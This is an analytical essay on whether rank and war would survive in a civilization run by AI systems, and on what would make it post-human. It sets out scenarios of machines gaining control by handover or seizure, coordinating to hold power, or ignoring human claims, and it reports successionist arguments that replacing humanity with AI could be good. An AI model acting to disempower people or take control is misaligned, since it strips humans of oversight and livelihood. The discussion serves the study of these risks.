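# Hierarchy and war in a civilization run by machines, and what would make it post-human

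## The question and the background it needs

A machine-run civilization is a large-scale social order in which AI systems make the decisions and do the work, whether or not humans still exist. None exists today. Researchers in AI safety, economics and political theory treat it as a possible result of AI systems that outperform people at nearly every task, and much of what they write concerns whether people would keep a say in affairs, an income, or their lives. Another question is whether machine societies would rank their members and fight one another, as large human societies have for as far back as written records go. If they did, what would justify calling them post-human, meaning no longer human in some stated respect?

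Suppose that AI systems replace, one at a time, every general, every official and every owner in the world. The tax office still sends the same demands under the same statute. A brigade commander still takes orders from a division commander and passes them to battalions. The owner of a block of flats still collects the rent and can still evict. Two states with a disputed border still keep armies on either side of it. Only the names on the organisation charts and land registers have changed. The question is whether anything has ended except human participation.

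In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think that more has ended than the charts would show. They argue that economies, states and cultures have given people roughly what they want for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they have had to keep people fed, trained and fairly content. In the American figures they cite, wages have taken about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending, which directs production, makes up about 70% of it. If machines do the work, the wages stop, and without large redistribution consumer spending shrinks too. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens have representation.

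So the tax office in the example formally survives, but the reason its officials had to care about taxpayers disappears. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher form of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through capital income or a state allowance, while their share of economic control shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food even though the economy is growing fast. Either can happen even if every office remains. The argument is a forecast from incentives. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has yet seen these systems operate without relying on people, so no past case can test the forecast directly. If it is right, the end of human participation removes a limit on how offices and armies behave, but gives no reason to expect them to disappear.

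The example also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that machines would take over the posts as they stand. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) writes that if machines fit into the "social slots" that humans had occupied, cities, nations, professions and firms need not change greatly. But if machines differ enough from people in what they cost and what they do well, other arrangements become more efficient, and the old posts may disappear. In that case, Hanson's best guess is that a robot society would be structured like the largest existing software systems, especially those spread across many firms. This analogy is of little help with rank or war, since software systems have no landlords or borders. One-for-one replacement is therefore a limiting case, useful because it changes only who holds the posts and so isolates how much of a civilization depends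 on that.

### Three separate claims

Talk of machine civilizations tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The capability claim is that AI systems could run a civilization, producing its goods, administering its rules, settling its disputes and defending it, with no human doing essential work. Engineering and economics are relevant to this claim. The continuity claim is that hierarchy and organised war would persist in such a civilization. Judging it requires knowing why hierarchy and war exist. If they come from human temperament, machines might have neither. If they come from scarcity, the difficulty of coordinating large numbers, or the absence of any authority above rivals, machines would face some of the same pressures. The post-human claim is that the resulting civilization deserves a new name. Facts alone will not settle this, because the answer depends on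 whether one is asking about its members, rulers, culture or structure.

Any of the three claims can fail while another holds. A machine authority strong enough to stop all fighting would confirm the capability claim and refute the half of the continuity claim about war. Either half of the continuity claim can also hold without the other, since a strictly ranked order can be at peace and two leagues of equals can fight. In the opening example, the capability claim is true by stipulation and the continuity claim looks true, but the post-human claim is still open because the members in charge are no longer human while the structure is exactly the one that humans built.

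An AI system's ability to do a general's job is often taken as evidence that there will be machine generals, but a system able to command a brigade might also make brigades pointless. If "post-human" means only that the members are not human, we can't infer from it that war, being a human habit, must have stopped, or anything else about war. The claim that hierarchy and war would continue is conditional on machines running a civilization, so someone who doubts they ever will can still ask what would happen if they did.

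### Institutions, emulations and singletons

An institution is a lasting set of rules and positions that shapes how members of a society deal with one another. A court, for example, consists of rules about who may sue and what counts as proof, together with the positions of judge, clerk and party. It does not include the building or the particular judge who sits this year, which is why a court can outlast its judges. The "societal systems" of Kulveit and colleagues are larger, since an economy or a state contains many institutions. It is harder to say whether a court would still be the same court if machines held every position, because some of its rules depend on facts about humans. Appointment for life, for instance, means something different for a judge who does not age and whom a technician can copy.

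The machines could be of two very different kinds. An emulation is a working copy of a particular human brain, run on a computer. As Hanson describes it, engineers would scan the brain, record the features and connections of its cells, and build a model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough copy would respond as the original person would. It would remember that person's past, make friends, have bosses, and feel fear or pride. Designed AI is software that engineers build or train to do tasks, without copying a particular brain. It need not have human motives or organise itself as humans do.

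Hanson describes a hierarchical society of emulations. Most would be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people, and their numbers would grow toward trillions, pushing wages down to about subsistence. Emulations could run at different speeds, with a typical one perhaps a thousand times faster than a human. He expects them to sort themselves by speed into status castes, with rulers usually running faster than their subordinates. Democracies would probably weight votes by speed. He thinks wars and revolutions among emulations are probably the main long-run danger to both humans and nature, because they might fit a few millennia of history into a few calendar years.

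These are deductions from economic assumptions about creatures that nobody has made, so they describe only a worked-out possibility. They make the continuity claim look easier to defend for emulations than for designed AI, because emulations would have human psychology and would fit easily into existing jobs, firms and governments. Hanson also argues that if designed AI later displaced emulations, it would inherit more of the old order than if it had displaced humans directly. In 2016 he expected emulations to come well before designed AI could do most jobs. So far events have gone the other way, since the systems now in use are designed AI and nobody has emulated a human brain. Present language models blur the contrast somewhat, because developers train them on human writing and they pick up human concepts and ways of arguing without copying anyone's brain.

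The remaining two terms describe how power is arranged at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A multipolar world has several independent powers and none above them, as the world of states does now.

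The term "singleton" covers more than world governments. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart. He also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, provided it coordinates behaviour at the level of world society. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton might contain a great variety of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, so the term leaves open how much hierarchy there is below the top level. The concept bears more directly on war, which needs at least two groups with no common authority able to stop them.

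### How machines might come to rule, and how far off that is

Machine rule could come about by gradual handover, by seizure, or after human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues describe a handover in which firms and states delegate more and more to machines because those that keep strict human oversight fall behind. This could happen without any machine plotting to take power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, contrasts them with older accounts in which AI systems rapidly take control. Extinction could follow from either route, and Kulveit and colleagues think even the gradual one could plausibly end that way. The question about rank and war arises in every case, because machines would hold whatever posts were left. After a handover, there may still be living humans with a stake in the answer.

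Present systems are a long way from this. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises, and Claude worked fully autonomously in no area the company measured. In November 2026 an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the same article, an Anthropic co-founder summarizes METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These figures describe research inside one software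 company, and no one has comparable figures for ministries or armies.

### The workshops on life after AGI

A small research community has formed to study what a society could look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Its main meetings have been a series of workshops that began with Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria on 14 July 2025. An "equilibrium" here is a state of society that would sustain itself once reached. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, lists the organisers as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, all of whom had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

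The announcement of that first meeting, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, gave the workshop's aim as safeguarding human interests after AI surpasses human abilities. Several of its discussion questions were broader, including whether agency would come to operate at ever-larger scales and whether future civilizations have several distinct "basins of attraction", meaning conditions that a society drifts toward from many starting points and then tends to stay in. The organisers also asked whether Malthusian conditions, in which population grows to the limit of its resources, would make it hard to preserve values that carry no competitive advantage. If there is only one basin, and it contains ranks and rival armies, the continuity claim is true more or less regardless of who builds the machines or how, whereas early choices could matter a great deal if there are several.

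Some of the talks, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, took rank or rivalry between states as a starting point. Richard Ngo expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and asked what healthy relations between unequals would be like, using parents and children as his model. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies survive repeated competition. In his model, citizens' welfare can hold up under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

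The second workshop met in San Diego on 3 December 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, stated two assumptions, that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control advanced AI or align it with their aims. The second assumption largely sets aside seizure by hostile machines and leaves handover as the case to study. The questions included how to redistribute economic power in a politically stable way and what happens when AI systems develop a parallel culture. The third workshop was planned for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. In their call, again titled *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the organisers asked what the political equilibrium is once humans are no longer necessary, what AI systems would be like as independent economic actors, and where their values would come from. The programme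 also listed a talk by Sean Lavelle on AGI and military strategic instability.

After the first meeting Duvenaud conceded, in remarks published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". *Gradual Disempowerment* had already admitted that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process it describes. Since both statements come from the same people, they should count as one judgement about what researchers had offered by the middle of 2025. That judgement does not show that no good trajectory exists. It also concerns human interests, which are separate from rank and war. Machines could live in peace and equality among themselves and leave people with nothing. They could also keep castes and armies while supporting humanity in a comfortable retirement, which is roughly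 what Hanson hopes for from his emulations.

Duvenaud also regretted that the organisers had not pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones. The continuity claim is far too imprecise as well. If any ordering of parts counts as hierarchy and any conflict counts as war, no possible civilization could prove the claim wrong.

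## What would make a civilization post-human

"Civilization" needs to be defined as carefully as "hierarchy" and "war", because one well-known definition would make the claim about hierarchy true no matter what the machines did.

### Two definitions of civilization

In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe compared the oldest known cities, in Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and the Maya lands of Central America, and listed ten traits that distinguished them from any village. The cities were larger and denser. A Sumerian city had perhaps 7,000 to 20,000 people, while a typical neolithic community had 200 to 400. Cities supported full-time specialists who grew no food, and farmers paid their surplus as tithe or tax to a god or a divine king. Monumental buildings displayed this surplus, and the priests, officials and commanders who took a major share of it formed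 a ruling class. The other traits were writing, exact sciences such as astronomy, sophisticated styles of art, regular long-distance trade, and a state to which people belonged by residence rather than kinship.

At least three of Childe's ten traits concern rank: the payment of surplus to a god or king, the ruling class and the state. If these traits are part of what "civilization" means, every civilization has a hierarchy by definition, including any run by machines. The claim that hierarchy always persists would then tell us nothing about how machines would organise themselves. If a million AI systems ran a planet's industry by agreement among equals, someone who held that claim could only reply that the systems did not count as a civilization. Organised war is not among the ten traits, although Childe mentions that the Sumerian city-king led in war, so his list leaves open whether every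 civilization has war.

Childe offered the list as everything archaeology could show the oldest cities had in common, not as binding on the future. He explained these features partly by poverty. Each farmer could spare only a tiny surplus, so there would have been no effective capital unless somebody concentrated it. A rich machine economy would lack that reason for a ruling class, though it might have others.

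There is also evidence that a society can have some of the traits without the others. *Criteria of Complexity in Evolution*, a cross-cultural study that starts from Childe's ten traits, reports a substantial correlation between signs of complexity in a database of prehistoric societies. This correlation is an empirical finding and can have exceptions. Çatalhöyük in Anatolia, for instance, was large and dense for its time, but archaeologists often classify it as a "proto-city" because it seems to have had no centralized rule. Archaeologists still disagree about how to classify such sites.

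The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* defines a civilization much more broadly, as an "interacting group of intelligent life forms". Tegmark defines life as any process that can retain its complexity and replicate, and intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Machines could meet all of these conditions. These conditions neither require nor exclude a ruling class, so the definition leaves open whether a machine civilization would have a hierarchy. But it also includes far too much. Wolves interact, reproduce and hunt together with some skill, so a wolf pack arguably counts as a civilization.

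A workable definition between these two is that a civilization is a large population of intelligent agents who depend on one another's specialised work and keep shared records. This keeps Childe's criteria of size, specialists and writing but drops rulers and the state. A machine society without ranks could then be a civilization, and finding one would refute the claim that hierarchy persists in all civilizations.

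### Four tests

If "post-human" means no longer human in some stated respect, at least four respects matter: who the civilization's members are, who makes its decisions, whose culture it carries, and whether its structure is new.

Under the membership test, a civilization is post-human when its members are not human beings. Most people would probably take the word to mean this. It also fits Tegmark's definition, since a group made up of a different kind of individual is a different kind of group. But it is hard to decide what counts as a different kind. *Life 3.0* compares computation to a wave, whose motion physicists can calculate without knowing what substance it travels through. If minds are like this, which is disputed, we would learn little about what sort of member someone is from knowing that they are made of silicon. An emulation would remember a human childhood, and to decide whether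 it is human we would need a theory of what a person is, which the test does not supply. We would also need a rule for telling members from equipment. In Childe's account, cities based membership on residence instead of kinship, which villages had relied on, and it is not clear what the basis would be among programs.

A civilization is post-human under the control test if non-humans make the decisions that shape it. The test is most appealing in cases where people survive without power. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, imagines machines that let human populations keep living in a wild or early farming state. Such a planet might have a great many people, but it would be odd to call its civilization theirs.

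Formal titles are a poor guide to control. The Sumerian farmer's surplus belonged to a god, but "quite real priests", as Childe points out, administered the god's estates, and Sumer was still a human civilization. The test must therefore be who holds power in practice (de facto), not who holds it under formal rules (de jure). It is hard to say how much de facto power machines must hold for a civilization to be post-human. Hanson suggests that robots might make most of the concrete decisions, those that need a detailed grasp of context, while humans perhaps go on choosing "key abstract, symbolic, and high-level policies". A parliament in that position might be in charge or might be a figurehead, depending on whether it could notice and correct a policy that had gone wrong. Corporations are also a hard case. Tegmark observes that these non-human entities already own most of the economy. If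 our civilization is still human, it must be because people make the decisions inside corporations, and the share of decisions they make can fall gradually.

A third proposal is that a civilization becomes post-human only when it no longer carries our culture. A civilization can outlive the people who founded it. Europeans took over the Egyptian calendar and the Sumerian divisions of the day and hour, which Childe treats as an inheritance of cultural capital. Machines that kept using human languages, law and mathematics would inherit our culture in the same way. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas goes further in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on the nature of intelligence. He argues that AI models "are human intelligence", whether or not they resemble individual people, because developers train them on the accumulated record of human thought.

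Inheritance may be too easy a standard, though. Childe also noted that Bronze Age Crete and classical Greece differed more from their supposed ancestors than those ancestors had differed from one another. A society can descend from a culture and leave most of it behind, so the test has to specify how much must survive, and there is no agreed measure of that. A civilization could also store human culture without living by it. An AI system, for example, might explain human ethics in detail while pursuing something else.

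The structure test follows Childe's method. He distinguished stages of society by how people got their food and organised themselves, while the species stayed the same. If "post-human civilization" is to name the stage after civilization, it should involve a change in organisation comparable to the change from village to civilization. Replacing each general and landlord with a machine would not be enough.

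But people have changed the structure of society before while remaining human. Agüera y Arcas calls the culture of cities "posthuman in the literal sense", since it arose long after our species did. He contrasts New Yorkers, who could not survive alone, with the equally human Pirahã of the Amazon, who have little specialisation and, by his account, no social hierarchy. In this sense, post-human civilization is thousands of years old and has no special connection with AI. The structure test therefore measures novelty, and another test is needed to determine whether that novelty has anything to do with humans. The structure test is still the most relevant to rank and war, because both are features of structure, but applying it requires criteria for when an institution has changed.

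### Five hard cases

The table applies the tests to five imagined societies. "Yes" means that the society is post-human in that respect.

| Society | Members | Who decides | Culture | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live on investment income while AIs decide | Only in part | Yes | Probably not at first | Open: firms and property may look the same |
| A society of emulations | Yes, unless a copied person is human | Same answer as for members | No | Partly: familiar jobs, but workers can be copied |
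| AIs trained on human writing, after human extinction | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Open |
| One designed mind with many bodies | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it was made | Yes |
| An active economy in which nothing is conscious | Yes | Yes | Depends on what it inherited | Open |

Formal and practical power differ most clearly when people live on investment income. Hanson describes a future in which robots do nearly all jobs and people have to live on assets such as stock, patents and real estate. The economy might double every month or so instead of every fifteen years, and asset values would grow about as fast, so even a modest portfolio could make its owner rich. People with no assets, insurance or charity could starve. Owners would depend on machines continuing to respect their claims. Hanson is hopeful because humans rarely kill their own retirees and take their things, but that restraint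 may or may not carry over to designed AI.

An outsider could have trouble telling this society from one in which people had kept control. Tolley considers a probe that watches for living things operating machinery. On Earth it would see humans driving vehicles, but never horses. If it found no living operators, an outsider might infer that machines were in charge, but the probe would also find none if people were "living in pods" and managing autonomous equipment from a distance. To learn who makes the decisions, the outsider would have to find out what happens when the people and the machines want different things.

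Whether a society of emulations is post-human depends mostly on whether a copy of a human being is a human being. If it is, the society has human members, rulers and culture, and only its structure is new. If it isn't, the society is post-human on two more counts. This seems to me a defect of the membership test, since two people could agree on every fact about how emulations live and still classify their society differently.

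AIs that outlive humanity would meet the tests at different times. They would plainly be post-human by membership and control from the day the last person died. Their culture would be ours at first and would change gradually, with no particular year in which it stopped being ours. Machines would write all the new books and settle all the new lawsuits, and later systems would presumably train on a record that was less and less human.

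Agüera y Arcas notes that AI models can be copied and forked, and can act separately or "link tightly into a single larger entity". If they became a single mind with many bodies, that mind would have no civilization on Tegmark's definition, because it would not be an interacting group. It would also lack the need that Childe saw behind writing, since temple officials invented records for colleagues and successors to read, and this mind would have neither. With only one member, there could be no ranks among members or war between groups. It may be hard for it to remain a single mind, however. Bodies that lost contact for long enough would act on different information and might form different plans, and it would then be uncertain how many minds there were.

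None of the four tests depends on consciousness, which Tegmark defines as subjective experience. His definitions of life, intelligence and civilization don't depend on it either, since they concern only what a system does. Unconscious machines could trade, keep records and fight, and their row in the table would be the same if they were conscious. But Tegmark thinks the difference is enormous, and in *Life 3.0* he writes that a cosmos settled by "high-tech zombie AIs" would be a meaningless waste of space, however fancy its architecture, because nobody would be there to experience it.

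Consciousness could be added as a fifth test, but it would not distinguish human societies from societies of conscious machines. It matters to whether a civilization has value of its own, but armies without it would do just as much damage to each other's factories.

### Whether the line can be sharp

The clearest criterion in the literature comes from work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian Steven J. Dick proposes that we may live in a postbiological universe, where intelligence has evolved from flesh and blood to AI, a product of culture rather than biology. He bases this on the likely age and lifetimes of technological civilizations and on the speed of cultural change. In the abstract of a lecture, *The Postbiological Universe*, he argues that cultural evolution changes things far faster than astronomical or biological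 evolution, yet SETI programmes typically assume that intelligence much older than ours is still biological. He thinks a civilization with a very long head start has probably become postbiological through cultural evolution.

The blog summary *Evolution from biological to mechanical* (2019) lists five assumptions behind Dick's argument: natural selection produces intelligence beyond Earth, that intelligence is older than ours, it leads to culture, the culture evolves, and increasing intelligence is a central goal of the culture's evolution. The last looks the most doubtful. A culture can change for a very long time in its religion, art or law without aiming at greater intelligence, and if most cultures change this way, their age would not make them postbiological. Dick concedes that he has not made the argument "with deductive rigour".

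Dick can draw a clear line between flesh and machine partly because he views civilizations from so far away. Tolley explicitly assumes that any transition is so short, by galactic standards, that an observer would be unlikely to catch one. That assumption doesn't help people living through a transition. Dick's line also differs from the one between human and post-human. The machine successors of an alien species would be postbiological but would never have been human. And since Dick's machines come out of their makers' culture, someone who applied the culture test could count them as a continuation of the same civilization.

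In Hanson's account of legacies, descent is a matter of degree, with no point at which heirs suddenly stop being ours. For billions of years, he argues, the most common way for creatures to influence the distant future has been to have offspring who share many of their details. Emulations would extend this strategy. A person whose brain was scanned would have great influence over the resulting emulations, and that person's parents and grandparents would have some. Designed robots would inherit less, although makers with access to emulations would probably borrow subsystems that worked like parts of emulated brains. But descendants can be a different kind of thing from their ancestors. Every human descends from animals that were not human, so even if machines were our descendants in the fullest sense, their civilization might not be a human one.

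Calling AIs our descendants can also make replacement sound acceptable. Tegmark describes a scenario in which people dwindle under a global one-child policy while machines treat them extremely well. The people view the machines with the pride of parents whose child is cleverer than they are. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the idea that humanity should not continue to exist "successionism", and the word also covers the broader view that replacement by AI would be acceptable or good. One form of successionism holds that AI systems acting on their own judgement should steer the world. Another holds that a universe in which only AIs felt anything could be better than one with people in it.

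Critics object that successionists have to name some quality that AIs would have more of, and that the usual candidates give absurd results when taken to the limit. On one standard measure of complexity, the most complex string of digits is a random one, so maximising complexity would mean filling the universe with noise. Critics add that more of an abstract quality may not make up for losing the particular things people value, such as a friendship. Defenders reply that a person might come to know a wise and compassionate AI and prefer it as an heir for ordinary reasons. They also doubt that humans ten thousand years from now would be any closer to us than machines would. The objection is strong against proposals to maximise one quantity, but much weaker against this modest version, which doesn't propose maximising anything.

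Successionism about control has no sharp line, because control can pass to machines gradually, from incorruptible AI clerks to systems that direct private lives, but successionism about experience has one at the death of the last human being who feels anything, provided that we know how to count emulations. A successionist and a critic could agree on every entry in the table above and disagree only about whether crossing the line would be good.

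Agüera y Arcas argues that no line separates a human civilization from a post-human one. He places AI in a series of "major evolutionary transitions", a term from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. In such a transition, entities that once replicated independently join into a larger one that can replicate only as a whole. They divide labour, and new ways of storing and passing on information arise to support the larger entity. Examples include the origins of complex cells and of insect colonies. At least in the later transitions, the older forms survived, as bacteria and solitary insects have. He regards cities and then industry as further steps, and AI as the latest, a partnership between people and electronics. He does not see AI agents as rivals for status, because they depend on people, wheat and cows even more than we do. He expects the meaning of "we" to change over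 the next century, and he thinks there will probably still be recognisable humans in ten thousand years but not in ten million.

This is a good description of the present, when neither side of the partnership could easily do without the other. He points out that an electromagnetic pulse that destroyed most American electronics would soon cause mass death, whereas one in 1924, when only half of households had electricity, would not have been a catastrophe. But the comparison with complex cells requires an entity that can replicate only as a whole, and humans and AI are not yet such an entity, because people can still have children without machines. If machines learn to build, power and repair themselves without people, the partnership will have been temporary, and it will be fairly easy to see where the human part of the civilization ended.

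## When an institution has changed and when it has only new holders

Whether machines would give civilization a new structure depends partly on how specifically we describe the old one. If "hierarchy" means only that some members of a society have more say than others, then ancient Egypt, a medieval abbey, a modern democracy and most chess clubs are all hierarchies, and hierarchy has survived every revolution on record. But few hierarchies have lasted even a century if the word means a particular set of ranks, with all their legal titles, duties and privileges. Two writers can therefore agree about every event and still disagree about whether hierarchy persisted or everything changed, and more historical research would not settle their dispute.

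In the nineteenth century Bolivia had eleven constitutions, Peru nine and Colombia eight, according to figures that the economists Acemoglu and Robinson cite in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*. The colonial systems of forced labour also disappeared. Yet in many Latin American countries, relations between landowners and farm workers changed little after colonial rule ended. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that persistence must refer to a cluster of institutions, such as the extent to which a state enforces property rights for most of its people, because specific institutions change a lot.

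This definition is reasonable, but it can treat very different arrangements as the same. In *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, Acemoglu and Robinson list serfdom, slavery, barriers to entering a trade and the risk of expropriation as ways property rights can be weak. A country that freed its serfs and then barred them from most trades would still have the same cluster, although a former serf might think a great deal had changed.

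The usual definitions of "institution" also emphasize continuity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining that year's economics prize, describes institutions as "almost by definition persistent". Streeck and Thelen (2005), in their *Introduction* to a book on rich democracies, complain that other scholars tend to understate change, or to treat every change as a minor adjustment that keeps the existing system going. With AI, it is probably easier to overstate change, because a machine serving as a judge is so striking that one may assume the court has changed as well.

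### Rules and players

In *Institutional Change*, the economist Douglass North distinguishes institutions from organisations. Institutions are the rules of the game. They consist of formal rules such as statutes, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and the way each is enforced. Organisations are the players, groups of individuals with a purpose, such as firms, political parties and schools. If machine-run firms replaced human ones under the same company law and business customs, only the players would have changed.

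But the new players might not leave the rules alone for long. In North's account, organisations learn whatever skills the rules reward, so if piracy pays best, they become better pirates. They also press for new rules when they expect to gain more from that than from making deals under the old ones. He writes that changes in relative prices have been the most common external source of institutional change in history. Cheap machine labour would change relative prices greatly, so North's account supports Hanson's suggestion that the old posts might not last.

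North also observes that a revolution can change formal rules overnight, while informal constraints change slowly. The American Revolution replaced a government, but prewar contracts stayed in force and most of the colonists' norms survived. Replacing people with machines could reverse this pattern. The statutes would stay the same, but the departing officials' habits, such as which small offences they ignored, might disappear the day they left. Machines that had learned from records of the officials' work might pick up some of these habits, but only those that left traces in the records.

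The economist Hodgson (2006) argues in *What Are Institutions?* that organisations are institutions as well as players, because they have internal rules: criteria for who belongs, principles about who is in charge, and a chain of command. North treats organisations as single players because it is a useful simplification, just as a mathematician plotting a satellite's path treats it as a particle even though it has parts. An army is a player among states and also a system of rules for its soldiers. The claim that "only the players changed" is therefore ambiguous until we know which game is meant.

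### Power on paper and power in practice

The control test for a post-human civilization already relied on the distinction between power under formal rules (de jure) and power in practice (de facto). Acemoglu and Robinson trace de facto power to a group's wealth, its weapons or its ability to act together. They use the distinction to explain how an elite that loses its formal privileges can compensate with bribery, lobbying or force.

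The rules on paper can also differ from the rules in practice. Hodgson argues that a law everyone ignores is not a rule in the relevant sense, because a rule has to be customary. Many drivers ignore speed limits. If a machine police force began to enforce the limit on every road at all times, the statute would not change, but drivers would in effect face a new rule.

Machines could also hold de facto power by acting together, even if they held no office and owned nothing. Large groups of people find this hard because each member is tempted to leave the effort to others. A million copies of one AI system with the same aims might find it much easier.

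### Four kinds of gradual change

Institutions often change without a revolution. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen describe four ways this happens, following Thelen's earlier work with Wolfgang Streeck.

Displacement removes old rules and introduces new ones. It can happen suddenly or slowly. In China and Cuba, for example, markets gradually drew people away from state-controlled arrangements. Layering adds new rules to old ones that stay in force. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, but they added voluntary private pensions alongside them, hoping that these would become relatively more important over time.

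In drift, the rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances change. Japan's governing party neglected to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there, so the old districts gave rural voters more and more weight. In conversion, the rules also stay formally the same, but people reinterpret them or use them for new purposes. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission and gradually became a broader community organisation.

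Which kind occurs depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can block change and on how much discretion the rules leave to those who apply them. Where defenders are strong, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if there is little discretion and drift if there is a lot. Where defenders are weak, the expected result is displacement if there is little discretion and conversion if there is a lot. An institution can also go through several changes in turn. Britain's House of Lords lost powers in 1911, gained members appointed for life in 1958, and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000. It kept its name but changed from a bastion of the aristocracy into a notable defender of civil liberties.

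Drift and conversion are the easiest to miss because the written rules stay the same. The tax office in the opening example is a case of drift, since it sends out its old demands after the state has stopped depending on human workers. Conversion could be much faster among machines than among people. Mahoney and Thelen mention unemployment benefits that go only to people who are "actively seeking work", a phrase that officials have to interpret. Human officials would interpret it in somewhat different ways, and their practice would tend to shift slowly. If one AI system decided every claim in the country, a single update could change what the phrase meant for everyone overnight.

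### Five questions

These distinctions can be combined into a test. The following list is a synthesis, and none of the authors above proposes it.

1. Have the rules changed, including the informal ones that people actually follow?
2. Have the means of enforcement changed?
3. Have the holders of the positions changed?
4. Has what the arrangement does changed?
5. Have the winners and losers changed?

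If an institution has only new holders, the answer is "yes" to the question about holders and "no" to all the others. The questions are separate so that a "no" to one isn't taken as the answer to the rest. They aren't meant to produce a score, because a change in enforcement might matter more than any number of new appointments. The question about winners and losers is included because Mahoney and Thelen regard institutions above all as instruments for distributing resources and power, so two arrangements with identical rules may differ in how they distribute them, which is what people fight over.

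### Augustus and the republic

Octavian won Rome's civil wars in 31 BC and, as Augustus, dominated the state until he died in AD 14. By his own account he changed very little. In his official autobiography, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, he claims that he handed the republic back to the senate and people, and that afterward he surpassed everyone in influence but had no more power than his colleagues in each office. In chapter 6, he writes that when the senate and people offered to make him sole overseer of laws and morals, he refused because the post was contrary to tradition. He then used the powers of a tribune, an old republican office, to carry out what the senate wanted.

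The rules changed only in part. The old offices continued, and later in Augustus's reign "the titles of officials remained the same", as the University of Richmond's *From Augustus to Tiberius* translates the historian Tacitus. But new rules were added to the old ones. According to *The Augustan Empire (44 B.C.—A.D. 70)*, Augustus received a ten-year command over provinces that contained almost the whole Roman army, and a law probably confirmed this. He governed the provinces through deputies while serving as consul in Rome, as Pompey had done a generation earlier. This is layering, and it was easier to accept because individual parts of it had precedents.

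Enforcement changed far more, because almost all the soldiers now answered to one man. Informal rules had begun to change before the settlement. According to an ancient account, the other magistrates walked behind Octavian at his triumph over Egypt instead of in front of him, "contrary to precedent". The Classical Association reprints the account in *Ancient History A Level Roman Period Study Timespan 1* (2026).

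Under Augustus, the people who held Rome's offices changed only in part. They still came from the upper class, although the extract *Tacitus on the Transition from Augustus to Tiberius* reports that war and judicial murder had removed the boldest of them. Tacitus also describes a change in what the offices did, as Augustus gradually absorbed the functions of the senate, the officials and even the law. Elections and debates had once helped decide who would lead Rome, but now they took place under a leader they could not remove. Surviving nobles who obeyed him prospered. The provinces also welcomed the new order, because they had suffered from extortionate officials and bribed courts under the republic.

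Neither Augustus nor Tacitus is neutral. The reference page *Augustus, Res Gestae* calls the autobiography propaganda, and Tacitus was a senator who wrote about a century later and disliked what the emperors had done to his class. Both say that the old offices survived, which is the part of the story we can be most confident about. Augustus's contrast between influence and power is less reliable. His command of the army was formally granted, so his advantage was partly legal, though he presented it as prestige.

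Rome's hierarchy persisted in these years, but the republic ended. Saying only that hierarchy persisted leaves out the change that mattered most to a senator, which was that competition for the highest place was over.

### An army of machines

Suppose that a state replaces every soldier and officer in its army with a machine but keeps the army's regulations and purpose. The army still meets Hodgson's conditions for an organisation, since it has members, someone in charge and a chain of command. Every position has a new holder, but the formal rules are unchanged by stipulation, though some, such as those on leave, rations and widows' pensions, would have nothing left to apply to.

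Enforcement would almost certainly change. North distinguishes enforcement by conscience, by retaliation from the other party, and by society or the state. A human soldier may obey because he thinks he should, because his comrades would turn on a deserter, or because a court martial could imprison him. Prison would do little to deter a program that a technician can pause and copy. Commanders would probably rely instead on retraining, deletion, or locks that keep a weapon from firing without a code.

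If designers made disobedience impossible, the army probably would not have rules at all. Hodgson points out that if the laws of nature left only one option, there would be no need for norms or sanctions. A general who gave orders to machines that could not refuse them would be operating equipment. The army might still have ranks on paper, but it would be closer to one very large weapon than to a group whose members follow commands.

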